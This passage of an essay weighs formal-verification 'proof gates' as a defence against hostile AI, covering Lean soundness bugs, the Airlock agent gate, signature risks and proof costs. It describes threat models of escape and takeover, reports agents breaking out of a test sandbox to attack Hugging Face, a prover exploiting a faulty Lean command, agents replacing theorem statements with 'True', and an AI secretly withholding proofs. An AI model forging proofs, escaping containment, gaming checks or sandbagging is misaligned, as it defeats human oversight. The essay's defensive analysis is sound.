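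Supporters can respond by protecting the database instead. Omohundro said elsewhere in the discussion that the aim is to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks, so that each system provably withstands a specified class of attackers. If the database is secure against every sequence of requests, nobody has to prove anything about the programs that send them. This is a good answer for software that defenders can replace, but many old databases will stay in use for years, and nobody can replace the human immune system with a verified version. For DNA, supporters rely instead on the list of approved sequences, which works only on machines that have the gate.

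### What happened in cryptography

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked in cryptography, is sceptical of the whole approach because of that field's decades of experience with security proofs. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Wei Dai worries that experts will declare a design safe and then discover that the proof is wrong, or that it used the wrong definition of "safe". Both happen a lot in cryptography, and researchers there took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than the safety of an AI.

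The definition of secure encryption shows how this can happen. An early version, from the 1980s, required that someone who intercepts an encrypted message learn nothing about its contents. It didn't cover an attacker who alters the message, sends it on and watches how the recipient reacts. Cryptographers took most of another decade to settle on a definition that did.

Cryptographers have usually checked each other's proofs by hand, so a machine would catch many of the wrong ones, but it wouldn't catch wrong definitions. Omohundro replied that people could begin with simpler rules, such as formal versions of voting procedures, and that AI will do most of the work. Wei Dai found that more feasible, but pointed out that a correctly implemented voting system doesn't stop anyone from making a bioweapon. Omohundro then described the simpler rules as a first stage for the more ambitious protections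 to build on.

AI might shorten those decades considerably. Researchers often improve a definition after someone finds an attack it missed, and AI can look for such attacks much faster than people. But if the defenders' AI is weaker than the attackers', it may not find the attacks that matter most.

### Where a stronger attacker would fight

Attackers can also use a security proof to learn which attacks to skip. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a review of proofs in cryptography, credits this observation to Brian Snow, a former official at the US National Security Agency. Suppose an attacker has 100 days and spends 20 on a gate's software and 20 on each of four other routes. If a proof rules out the software route, the attacker can spend 25 days on each of the others. The review adds that when designers change a system to make a proof work, they sometimes make it more complicated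 and open up new attacks that the proof doesn't cover.

Defenders can also move their effort to the other four routes, but a stronger attacker is more likely to find a sixth.

Some of those routes avoid the regime. In the Dickson discussion, one commenter said a hostile AI's obvious plan would be to build somewhere hidden, underground or in space, and let self-replicating machines produce whatever a takeover required. Gates on everyone else's equipment would make no difference. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". A possible solution is a network of sensors that provably report only forbidden activity, so rival countries might allow them on their territory. But Omohundro admitted to not yet understanding the dynamics well.

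An attacker could also manipulate people. Wei Dai asks what it means to own something securely if you live in an impregnable fortress and an AI uses a convincing but wrong philosophical argument to persuade you to adopt its goals. The attack would succeed even though all the locks worked as specified. A specification against such manipulation has to define when a person has been "subverted", and Wei Dai doesn't see how to do that without a theory of what the person's goals are.

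A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for a conservative model of human psychology, and another tried to sketch one. The sketch assumes that no message shorter than N bits can take control of a person, lets the AI communicate one bit at a time, and limits how often people may use it. Nobody knows a safe value for N. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of plain text, so a strict limit would let the AI communicate very little. The limit also applies only to an AI that the defenders have contained, so it would not stop an outside AI from phoning the biosafety board.

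*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* supports verification as one layer of defence among several, but concedes that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could probably escape from a formally verified system through a physical signal that the proofs ignore. It bets that AI will become vastly better than humans at writing proofs before such a superintelligence exists, and that defenders can use the time in between.

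Omohundro's long-term plan requires all AIs to operate on a single proven infrastructure, and even Omohundro thinks the risk is highest before that infrastructure exists. During that period, attackers may already have very strong AI, while the gates cover only some of the machines that matter.

### The cost of waiting for proofs

The period could last longer if proofs slow the defenders down. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro proposed that an AI "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting" if it can't prove that its program meets the safety requirements. A commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification.

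The rule is a reasonable safety standard, and societies already forbid some dangerous activities without a licence, but those who follow it may fall behind those who don't. Suppose two groups start with equally capable AI. One waits for proofs and doubles its AI's capability every six months, while the other doubles it every four. After two years, the first group's AI is 16 times as capable as it was and the second's is 64 times, so the careful group faces an AI four times as capable as its own. A law could hold every company in a country to the same rule, but it wouldn't slow down a rival state or a criminal group.

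*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* raises a similar concern about any demanding standard of evidence. Writing a complete argument that outsiders can audit is much harder than collecting enough evidence to convince one expert who studies it at length. A company might meet the higher standard only by accepting a "safety tax" so large that it could no longer compete with more reckless developers. Gates can also make AI less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of AI agents that carry out transactions. Blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely.

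Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software will ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds also doesn't think people can stay safe by building AI only as a tool, because anyone can ask a tool for the best next action, carry it out, and repeat. Omohundro replied that the gates are meant to stop this, since the resulting agent would still need a proof to use a gated machine. But Omohundro also thinks that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm, so controlling large data centres wouldn't be enough.

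For software, the cost argument is getting weaker. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions built a system in five weeks with verification at every layer, from the application to a chip design ready for manufacture. It concludes that verification, long an extra cost, is now essential to productive work with AI. This is a single case, and the person was a formal methods specialist. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also predicts that AI coding agents will make verification practical for many more infrastructure components.

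The objection remains strong for actions in the physical world. Making it easier to prove things about code doesn't give a hospital robot or a self-driving lorry an accurate model of the people around it. If their owners had to wait for such a model, they would lose business to competitors who didn't wait.

### Four disagreements

The two sides disagree on one question for each of the defenders' four jobs:

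- *Checking proofs:* could a much stronger AI find a flaw in the checker or in the hardware that runs it?
- *Producing proofs:* will AI make proofs cheap and fast enough that people don't go around the gates?
- *Writing specifications:* can people with modest AI help write rules that a stronger system can't satisfy while still causing harm?
- *Finding and closing enforcement gaps:* can defenders close the remaining routes before a stronger attacker finds one, perhaps one that involves no gated machine at all?

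## Whether a proof check stays reliable against a much stronger prover

Computer scientists have established strong versions of the claim that an ideal proof checker works as well against a strong prover as against a weak one. These results don't cover flaws in the particular program and chip that a real gate uses. Between July and September 2026, people working with AI found at least five ways to make one of the most widely used proof checkers accept a false statement.

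### Soundness against an unlimited prover

Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not prime. Finding its factors takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the claim. The pair is called a *certificate* for the claim. The number 8,053 is prime, so no pair of smaller whole numbers passes the same test, and even a prover with unlimited intelligence could not find one.

*NP* is the class of problems in which every true claim has a reasonably short certificate that a fast check accepts, and no false claim has one. The second property, called *soundness*, holds against provers of any strength because no such certificate exists for a false claim. Formal proofs fit this pattern. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare them to the certificates that cryptographic protocols produce, which a small trusted checker can test regardless of who made them.

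Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, prove a similar result about a loop in which an AI proposes candidates and a checker tests each one. A "yes" from this loop is correct however poor the AI is, but a "no" is less reliable. If no procedure can decide the problem in general, any AI with a limited number of attempts will give up on infinitely many cases that do have an answer. So we can't conclude that a design is dangerous because a search found no proof of safety, or that it is safe because a search found no attack.

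A single forged proof shows that a checker has a flaw, but no amount of testing can establish that the checker never accepts a false statement, because that claim covers infinitely many inputs.

A limited checker can verify more claims if it can question the prover. In an *interactive proof*, an idea from the 1980s, the checker sends random challenges that the prover must answer. A false claim may pass by luck, but the checker can make that chance arbitrarily small. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in *PSPACE*, which can be solved with moderate memory but may take enormous time. This result is usually written IP = PSPACE.

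The main tool behind it is the *sum-check protocol*. Suppose a prover claims that a polynomial g in 100 variables adds up to K over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. There are about 10³⁰ settings, too many for the checker to add up, so it asks the prover for a polynomial h(x) in one variable, which should be the same sum with the first variable left open. The checker tests whether h(0) + h(1) = K, then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify that h(r) is the sum over the other 99 variables when the first is set to r. After 100 rounds no sum is left, and the checker can test the last claim itself by evaluating g at a single point.

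If K is wrong, the true h fails the first test, so a cheating prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values. If the checker picks r at random from p possibilities, the two polynomials agree at r with probability at most d/p. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. With degree 3, 100 rounds and p around 2 × 10¹⁸, the prover's total chance of cheating successfully is below one in a quadrillion. A smarter prover can't improve these odds unless it can predict the random numbers.

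By Shamir's theorem, a safe finite system has a short interactive proof of its safety even if an ordinary proof would be far too long to read. But the prover would have to carry out an enormous computation, which even a very capable AI may be unable to do.

The short cryptographic certificates that researchers have proposed for AI agents usually have a weaker kind of soundness than full proofs. They compress a long proof so much that false statements also have certificates that pass. Their soundness depends on attackers being unable to find such certificates. Checking the whole proof avoids this dependence on the attacker's limits.

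### What surrounds the kernel

Most AI-written proofs now use Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant*, which is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean comes with many programs, called *tactics*, that search for proofs. Tactics can be large, complex and full of mistakes, and this is tolerable because a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks every step of the proofs they produce. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in algebra, explains that a Lean proof is as trustworthy as the kernel. A flaw that lets the kernel accept a false statement is called a *soundness bug*.

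A single bug that lets an attacker prove a false statement is enough to defeat every gate that uses the same checker. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the attacker can then prove any safety claim.

Attackers can sometimes add an *axiom*, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, instead of exploiting a bug in the kernel. Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof, adds an axiom. So does a shortcut that runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this shortcut requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and that known compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements.

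Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in one of Lean's text-handling functions, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Exploiting the flaw made Lean's editor show the check marks of a finished proof beside an absurdly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel was sound, and listing the axioms the theorem depends on exposes the trick.

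A prover may find such loopholes without anyone telling it to cheat. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one search command report success even though the theorem had not passed the normal kernel check. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) shows DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, attempting a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition. Its proof looks like a normal induction, but falls back on the faulty command when the usual methods fail at the crucial step. The file compiled, but an audit of its axioms flagged it.

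*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that exploiting proof checkers will become common, because AI agents rewarded for getting through a proof gate will learn to exploit whatever flaws it has. The essay adds that a model which has learned to defeat both the Lean kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably deceive many people as well. That worry seems fair, and it implies that the training that makes provers useful to defenders may also teach them to attack checkers.

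The third method is to change what the theorem means. "5 is the greatest element of {1, 5, 9}" is false, because 9 is larger. But if the prover can redefine "greatest element" to mean "element", the statement looks the same and is easy to prove. In the DNA synthesiser, an attacker writing a software update might redefine "is on the approved list" to mean "is a sequence of letters". The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and the machine would then make any sequence requested.

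### Kernel flaws found in 2026

Almost every major proof assistant has had a soundness bug, usually one that nobody would run into by accident. AI has made it much easier to look for these bugs.

Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean in July 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and according to Lean's notes on the repair (2026), such code already had more direct ways to cheat. The flaw did not affect the method that Lean's developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs.

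The next one was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. It contained no placeholder, and Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data definitions. According to Lean's notes for the following release (2026), the flaw could be exploited even through the recommended method.

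The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different language. The developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that nanoda did check the part the kernel skipped. But the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the proof hid its false step behind an expression that this bug let through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report with a small example.

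In September Lean's developers fixed three more flaws. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and the third was in how Lean manages memory. All three required deliberately constructed input, so Lean's September release notes (2026) say that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, which is what a proof gate receives. Nanoda also wrongly accepted input that exploited one of the kernel flaws.

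A smaller kernel would have fewer places for such mistakes. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz episode, asks why Lean's kernel contains so much, but also notes that Isabelle, an older proof assistant, has had soundness bugs too. Lean's kernel handles complicated data types directly, which makes proofs shorter and more convenient. The 300-line MetaMath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro admire leaves more of that work to the proof. Lean's design is sensible for mathematicians, but for a gate on a dangerous machine, it could be reasonable to accept longer proofs in exchange for a simpler checker.

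Another approach is to verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean, written in Lean, with a proof that parts of it are correct. The work exposed a soundness bug. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker for Linux, whose kernel runs small programs supplied by users, much like Necula and Lee's packet filters. Keel is meant to replace BCF, an earlier checker for proofs about these programs. Keel's developers tried to prove one of BCF's rules correct and found that it was wrong. They then built a 13-step certificate that derives a false statement. Linux accepts their forged certificates with BCF's checker but rejects them with Keel.

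BCF also left some proof steps unchecked. In the programs its designers used to evaluate it, 7.2% of the proof steps in the checker went unchecked. Correct proofs routinely used these steps, so ordinary use would never have revealed the problem.

Verifying a proof checker still requires trusting another checker, which has to accept the proof that the first is correct. But verification makes forging a proof much harder, because the forger has to find a mistake that was missed both in designing the checker and in trying to prove it correct.

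### Defences against hostile proofs

Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to mislead the reader or attack the computer. Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group and recommends a tool called comparator for them.

The defender first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, because Lean proofs can contain programs that run during the build and could otherwise take over the machine. It exports the finished proof as plain data, takes the data out of the sandbox and has the kernel recheck the whole proof. Finally, it confirms that the submission proves the theorem in the trusted file and uses only permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones.

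AI provers now commonly work under such rules. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) freeze the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so their agents can change only the proof. For newly generated problems, a separate agent writes the statement before the prover sees it, which stops the prover from choosing an easier one.

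*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) adds the kind of guard against redefined words that would catch the "greatest element" trick. A second AI then reviews each proof without seeing how the first one worked. The framework accepts a file only if the checker and the reviewer approved exactly the same version, which it confirms with a digital fingerprint.

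Strict rules also reject honest proofs. On a set of 100 software-verification tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with Lwin's framework solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules but only 88 under the three-axiom rule. Some of the existing projects contained unfinished lemmas or relied on compiled calculations, so proofs that built on them inherited the extra axioms. A gate would have to reject these proofs until someone fixed those projects.

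Comparator can't check whether a statement is the right one to prove. Lean's documentation for the tool gives the example of a problem where the solver must fill in the blank in "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ___". A solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank, which makes the proof trivial. *Adversarial inputs* points out that a correct checker also won't stop an attacker from using valid definitions to mislead a human reader, for example by changing one that a reviewer is unlikely to open.

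Independent kernels are the best protection against bugs in the main one. A 2026 presentation from Lean lists several, including nanoda and Lean4Lean, and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that a single kernel would miss. How much they help depends on how independent they are. Lean4Lean shared the July flaw because it had copied the relevant part of the official kernel, and nanoda shared one of the September flaws, which Lean4Lean probably did not have. Going by the published accounts, a gate that required approval from current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean would have rejected all of these forgeries.

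Keeping the checker current matters a great deal. A copy of nanoda one week out of date accepted the Collatz proof, and a gate inside a laboratory machine might easily be years out of date.

The flaws found in proof checkers so far have been repairable, and stronger AI has helped find them before anyone is known to have used them against a real gate. A small, fixed program should eventually run out of bugs, especially if people verify it, so a weak defender is much better off relying on proof checking than on most alternatives. But the defender has to finish removing the bugs before relying on the gate, because an attacker who is better at finding them needs only one forged proof to get through.

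### What the Airlock guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues have proved a theorem about a complete gate called the Airlock, which sits between an AI agent and its tools. The Airlock has a model of each tool that lists every state the system might pass through during a call, including states that the call doesn't cause, such as when a hotel cancels a room.

Let v be what the agent sees, C the contract's conditions and i the input to the tool. Write D(i, s, s′) if the model says that a call starting in state s could pass through state s′. For every state s of the running contract that matches v and satisfies C, the agent has to prove two things:

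- there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′);
- every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C.

Without the first condition, the agent could make a call that nobody had analysed. If the model contained no states for some unusual input, "every state in the model is safe" would be true simply because there were no states to check. The second condition keeps the call within the contract.

In the travel example, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros. Suppose it has already booked one night for 900 euros and wants to book a second for m euros. Under the model, the total committed during the call will be at most 900 + m, so the agent has to prove that 900 + m ≤ 2,000. It can do this for any price up to 1,100 euros. At 1,150 the statement is false and the booking can't go ahead. Nobody has to set a limit for each night, so the agent can split the money however it likes.

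The system may change while the agent is writing its proof, so the Airlock keeps running small control steps, which take a new reading and can end the contract if it is about to be broken. The agent states how many of these steps its proof allows for, and must show that the call will still be safe after any number up to that limit. If checking takes longer than the limit allows, the proof expires.

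The main theorem is that once a contract has started, its conditions hold at every instant until it closes, for every agent and every sequence of requests. The proof is another induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the conditions, and each control step or approved call that begins in such a state passes only through states that also satisfy them. The proof does not depend on the agent's intelligence or intentions.

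The theorem assumes that the checker is sound, the Airlock runs as designed, the control steps comply with the contract, and the tool models cover everything that can happen. If the booking service adds a 50-euro fee that its model leaves out, a booking for 1,090 euros passes the check and brings the family's total spending to 2,040 euros. A further theorem extends the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the real world. It assumes that the records stay accurate and that the conditions in the contract are enough to protect what the parties care about.

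All this works for any agent only if the agent is isolated, meaning it can affect the outside world only through approved calls. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's memory or passwords. Its only network connection would be to the company that runs the agent's model, and only if the contract allows it.

The theorem covers every agent that the sandbox contains, but a more capable agent is more likely to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment that it had tested beforehand. As Kang and Kim recount, the agents combined several unknown vulnerabilities and got out through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an agent escaped from the Airlock in a similar way, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer protect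 the family's passport.

The hotel ratings are another weak point. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10, which an AI model with a fixed prompt assigns after looking at photos and reviews. The parties agree to treat this rating as true. The Airlock records each rating, so an agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. But a clever agent that can influence the photos or reviews might persuade a weaker model to give a 7, and the proof would still be valid. Contracts that avoid such judgements are safer, though they can't cover everything people want from a travel agent.

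### Hardware and cryptography

Both parties to a contract need to know that the other side's computer is running the real Airlock. They rely on *remote attestation*, in which a processor uses a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement about the software it is running. Ciliberto and colleagues say anyone can then host the Airlock, because the parties check the software rather than the host's identity.

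Researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware by physical attack. A host who extracted the key could run a fake Airlock that signs the expected statements without checking any proofs. It would therefore still be wise to choose a host that has little to gain from cheating. The problem is worse for gates on laboratory machines or GPUs, because these may spend years in the attacker's building.

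Attestation and signed lists also depend on cryptography, which protects them only if forging a signature takes too long to be practical. Cryptographers expect that it does because certain mathematical problems seem hard, but nobody has proved that they are. Secure digital signatures also require P ≠ NP, which means roughly that finding a certificate can be much harder than checking one, and nobody has proved that either.

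Beliefs of this kind can turn out to be wrong. SIKE, an encryption scheme built to withstand quantum computers, relied on a problem about elliptic curves that experts had studied for about a decade. In July 2022 it advanced to the fourth round of the US government's competition for new encryption standards. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key of SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

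Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, before SIKE existed. An AI that knows the mathematical literature well might find other such connections that people have missed. Defenders therefore shouldn't assume that a problem is hard merely because people have failed to solve it.

If someone forged the biosafety board's signature on a list that included a lethal sequence, the synthesiser would make the strand, even though every proof about the machine would still be correct. The board could move to another signature scheme, such as one that relies only on a hash function, a kind of digital fingerprint that is hard to reverse. But the machines also use signatures to check that instructions come from the board. If the old scheme is broken before the switch, the board can't safely send out the replacement, and somebody has to visit each machine. Manufacturers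 could avoid this by requiring two very different kinds of signature from the start, so that an attacker would have to break both.

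## Whether trusted tools can produce proofs fast and cheaply enough

A sound proof checker helps defenders only if someone can produce proofs for it to check. For decades hardly anybody could, because proving a program correct took far more work than writing it. AI has now made proofs easy to produce for much ordinary software, but not for everything a gate depends on.

### What proofs used to cost

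The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of code per person per year. The researchers had to develop many of their own tools, so a second attempt would have taken less work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source program, took about three person-years over five years.

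The helicopter that withstood DARPA's expert attackers shows what this work could achieve. Engineers installed the verified seL4 kernel on its mission computer to separate critical software from unverified programs. Most of the software on board had no proof. The attackers started with control of one unverified program, but the kernel kept them from reaching the rest of the software.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to completely change the economics of producing proofs, but language models still failed often that year. When Tegmark and other researchers tested ordinary language models on "vericoding" in 2025, the models succeeded 82% of the time in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

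Those rates are now out of date. In 2026, Ganguly and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 search tools but no extra training. It proved or refuted all 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of small verified programs, and 597 of 600 tasks drawn from industrial verification. The researchers then generated harder statements about translated Rust programs, and the system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with 30 minutes allowed for each. Some of the unproved statements may have been false, because the generator is designed to produce false statements as well as true ones.

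### A few dollars a line

Benchmarks contain short, tidy problems, but Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, 2026). Some of the code was already in SymCrypt and some was experimental.

A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. People and AI agents turn the published cryptographic standards into formal specifications, which experts review. The agents then write a theorem for every function but leave out the proofs, so that any missing condition can be found before other work depends on it. Once reviewers approve the main theorems, many agents fill in the proofs in parallel. During that stage, they can't change the code or specifications without human approval.

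The agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for about 5,100 theorems. Ho and colleagues estimate the average cost at "a few dollars per line of Rust code", though it varies widely between algorithms and models. In a presentation on Lean, its creator Leonardo de Moura quotes Ho as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it". Early in the project, the team needed about six months to verify one layer of one algorithm. By September 2026, an agent could formalise, implement and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review.

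The work also exposed bugs, including one in an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. The faulty function compares two lists of numbers and should return 255 if they match and 0 if they don't. It combines all the differences into one number d, between 0 and 65,535. It should then subtract 1 from d, divide by 65,536 and round down, but the programmer had divided by 256 instead.

If d is 1, the faulty version computes 0/256 and correctly returns 0. But if d is 65,535, it computes 65,534/256, which rounds down to 255, so the function reports a match between two different lists. A test that changed only the last bit of one number would have missed the error. A proof has to cover every value of d, so no proof could succeed until someone fixed the code.

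### Signal, 123 libraries and a compiler

SymCrypt's proofs cover the Rust source code, so users still have to trust the compiler. Google DeepMind avoided that dependence in November 2026, when its AlphaProof Code system verified the compiled Arm version of libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal.

Researchers and AI models wrote the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running Google's Gemini also described in Lean what each processor instruction does. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million connecting it to the individual instructions. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the verification took four weeks, and the system also proved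 that two deliberately broken versions were insecure.

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. They also assume that the low-level cryptographic operations work correctly. Tegmark has presented a separate project to verify curve25519-dalek, a library of such operations. DeepMind hasn't disclosed what its work cost. The work benefited from earlier verification by the Signal Foundation, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, so a program that nobody had tried to verify might take longer than four weeks.

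Anthropic and the verification company Theorem worked on far more programs but proved less about each one. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The project began with existing *fuzz harnesses*, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a claim about every possible input and then tried to prove it in Rocq, an older proof assistant. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

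The attempts uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. But *Pre-QED* (2026) shows that such a proof covers only one way of using a library, so it can hold while the library still has bugs. For example, a proof for a harness that always opens a file, reads it and closes it once would be correct even if closing the file twice let an attacker take over the computer.

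A gate has an advantage here over a general-purpose library, which may have hundreds of functions that programs can call in any order. The gate's designers can give it very few commands and prove properties of all of them.

The port of CompCert from Rocq to Lean tested whether AI could handle one large, interconnected proof. The ported part had grown to 149,000 lines of Rocq, and the Lean version needed 4,908 separate proofs. One expert directed parallel agents, which finished in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with them gave technical direction. The agents had an existing proof to work from, so the six weeks aren't directly comparable with the three person-years spent on the original.

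The port also showed one way that producing proofs quickly can go wrong. Before most of the proofs were begun, an audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to the single word "True". Lean would have accepted a proof of each one, but those proofs would have proved nothing about the compiler. Wang and colleagues repaired the statements and repeated the audit until the translation was ready.

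With the proof in place, GPT-6-astra took 24 hours of active work to produce 106 modified versions of the compiler that passed a full proof check, about one every 14 minutes. On a set of small tests, programs compiled with the best version ran 11.7% faster than those compiled with the original CompCert. Defenders will need this kind of speed because every security update to a gate requires a new proof.

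### What a gate would cost

Ho and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for other software. The estimate assumes that AI-written proofs cost three dollars per line of code. SymCrypt has about one line of core specification for every six lines of code. A typical algorithm's specification is about 300 lines long and takes a few days to review, so a reviewer handles perhaps 100 lines a day. A gate might have 10,000 lines of code, and a large system 10 million. The table's middle row covers the small, widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines that *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers a lower-risk place to start.

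| Lines of code | By hand, at seL4's rate | AI-written proofs | Human review of specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 person-years | $30,000 | 17 days |
| 200,000 | 460 person-years | $600,000 | 1.5 person-years |
| 10 million | 23,000 person-years | $30 million | 74 person-years |

A large company or a government could afford $30 million, so the cost of proofs alone no longer rules out verifying a system of 10 million lines. Finding people to review its specifications would be harder. The last row is also probably too optimistic, because cryptographic code can be checked against published standards, while the intended behaviour of a large old system may exist only in its code and its users' habits. The parts of such a system interact in ways that a cost per line doesn't account for.

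Defenders can save most of this money by verifying only the gates. But a gate mustn't depend on the millions of unverified lines of code around it. If a DNA synthesiser's gate is an ordinary program running on Linux, an attacker who takes over Linux can switch it off. The gate could instead run on a small verified kernel, as the critical software on the helicopter did. A kernel the size of seL4, a 10,000-line gate and a cryptographic library the size of SymCrypt's verified part come to about 35,400 lines. At three dollars a line, the proofs would cost about $106,000 even if defenders wrote them all from scratch. Every machine of the same design could then use them.

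A gate like the Airlock needs a new proof for each action, so speed matters as well as cost. Ganguly and colleagues report that a Lean server takes about 0.2 seconds to process a submission once it has loaded its libraries. Proving that a hotel booking fits within a budget takes only simple arithmetic, so it should be quick. But the hardest proofs in their tests each used more than 300 AI agents. That would be reasonable for a software update but impractical for a drone that has to decide whether to turn.

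### Whether weaker AI can do the work

The SymCrypt, Signal and open-source library projects all used closed models from leading AI companies. Using a closed model doesn't affect a proof's validity, but if only one company's model can repair a gate's proofs, the gate depends on that company for every update. The strongest provers may not be for sale. For example, an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, 13 million lines long, in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

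Most verification doesn't need a prover that strong. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, completed most of the SymCrypt proofs. Proofs shorter than 100 lines make up more than half of the total proof text, and only 14 proofs are longer than 500 lines.

Stronger models helped most with the hard proofs that remained. Ho and colleagues compared three newer models on seven of them. Only Opus 5 finished each proof in a single session, and it was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 at about 40% of the cost. A defender with an older model could therefore expect to pay more and get stuck more often, but could still do much of the proof work.

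Better tools can make up for some of the difference. *RAIN* (2026) describes a lightweight agent that specialises in Rocq proofs. The agent proved over 90% of the theorems in a project published after its language model was released, so the model couldn't have memorised the proofs. It also cost much less than general coding agents.

Persistence also helps, although it can become expensive. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved 22 theorems about a C library for compressed files, but they needed 1,595 sessions for its main decoding function.

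These results suggest that trusted AI about a year behind the frontier could produce the proofs for a small gate if people had designed the gate to be easy to verify. They don't show that a model anyone can download could do it today. Defenders could test that fairly cheaply by giving such a model the SymCrypt theorems without their existing proofs and counting how many it can prove.

### When the strongest prover holds back

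If a hostile AI refuses to supply a proof, or pretends it can't find one, defenders can usually ask a rival system for it. That doesn't work if only the hostile system can find the proof, or if all the capable systems withhold it because they are copies of the same model.

Defenders can test for withholding by mixing in problems they already know how to solve. If a system secretly holds back on a random 5% of its tasks, the chance that it passes all of 100 such tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But a clever system would hold back only on problems that weaker provers can't solve, where defenders have no known solutions to compare.

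Engineers might also weaken a rule when the AI doesn't produce a proof. Suppose the AI reports that it can't prove that a synthesiser destroys every partial strand, but offers a quick proof for complete strands. Engineers facing a deadline might accept the narrower proof.

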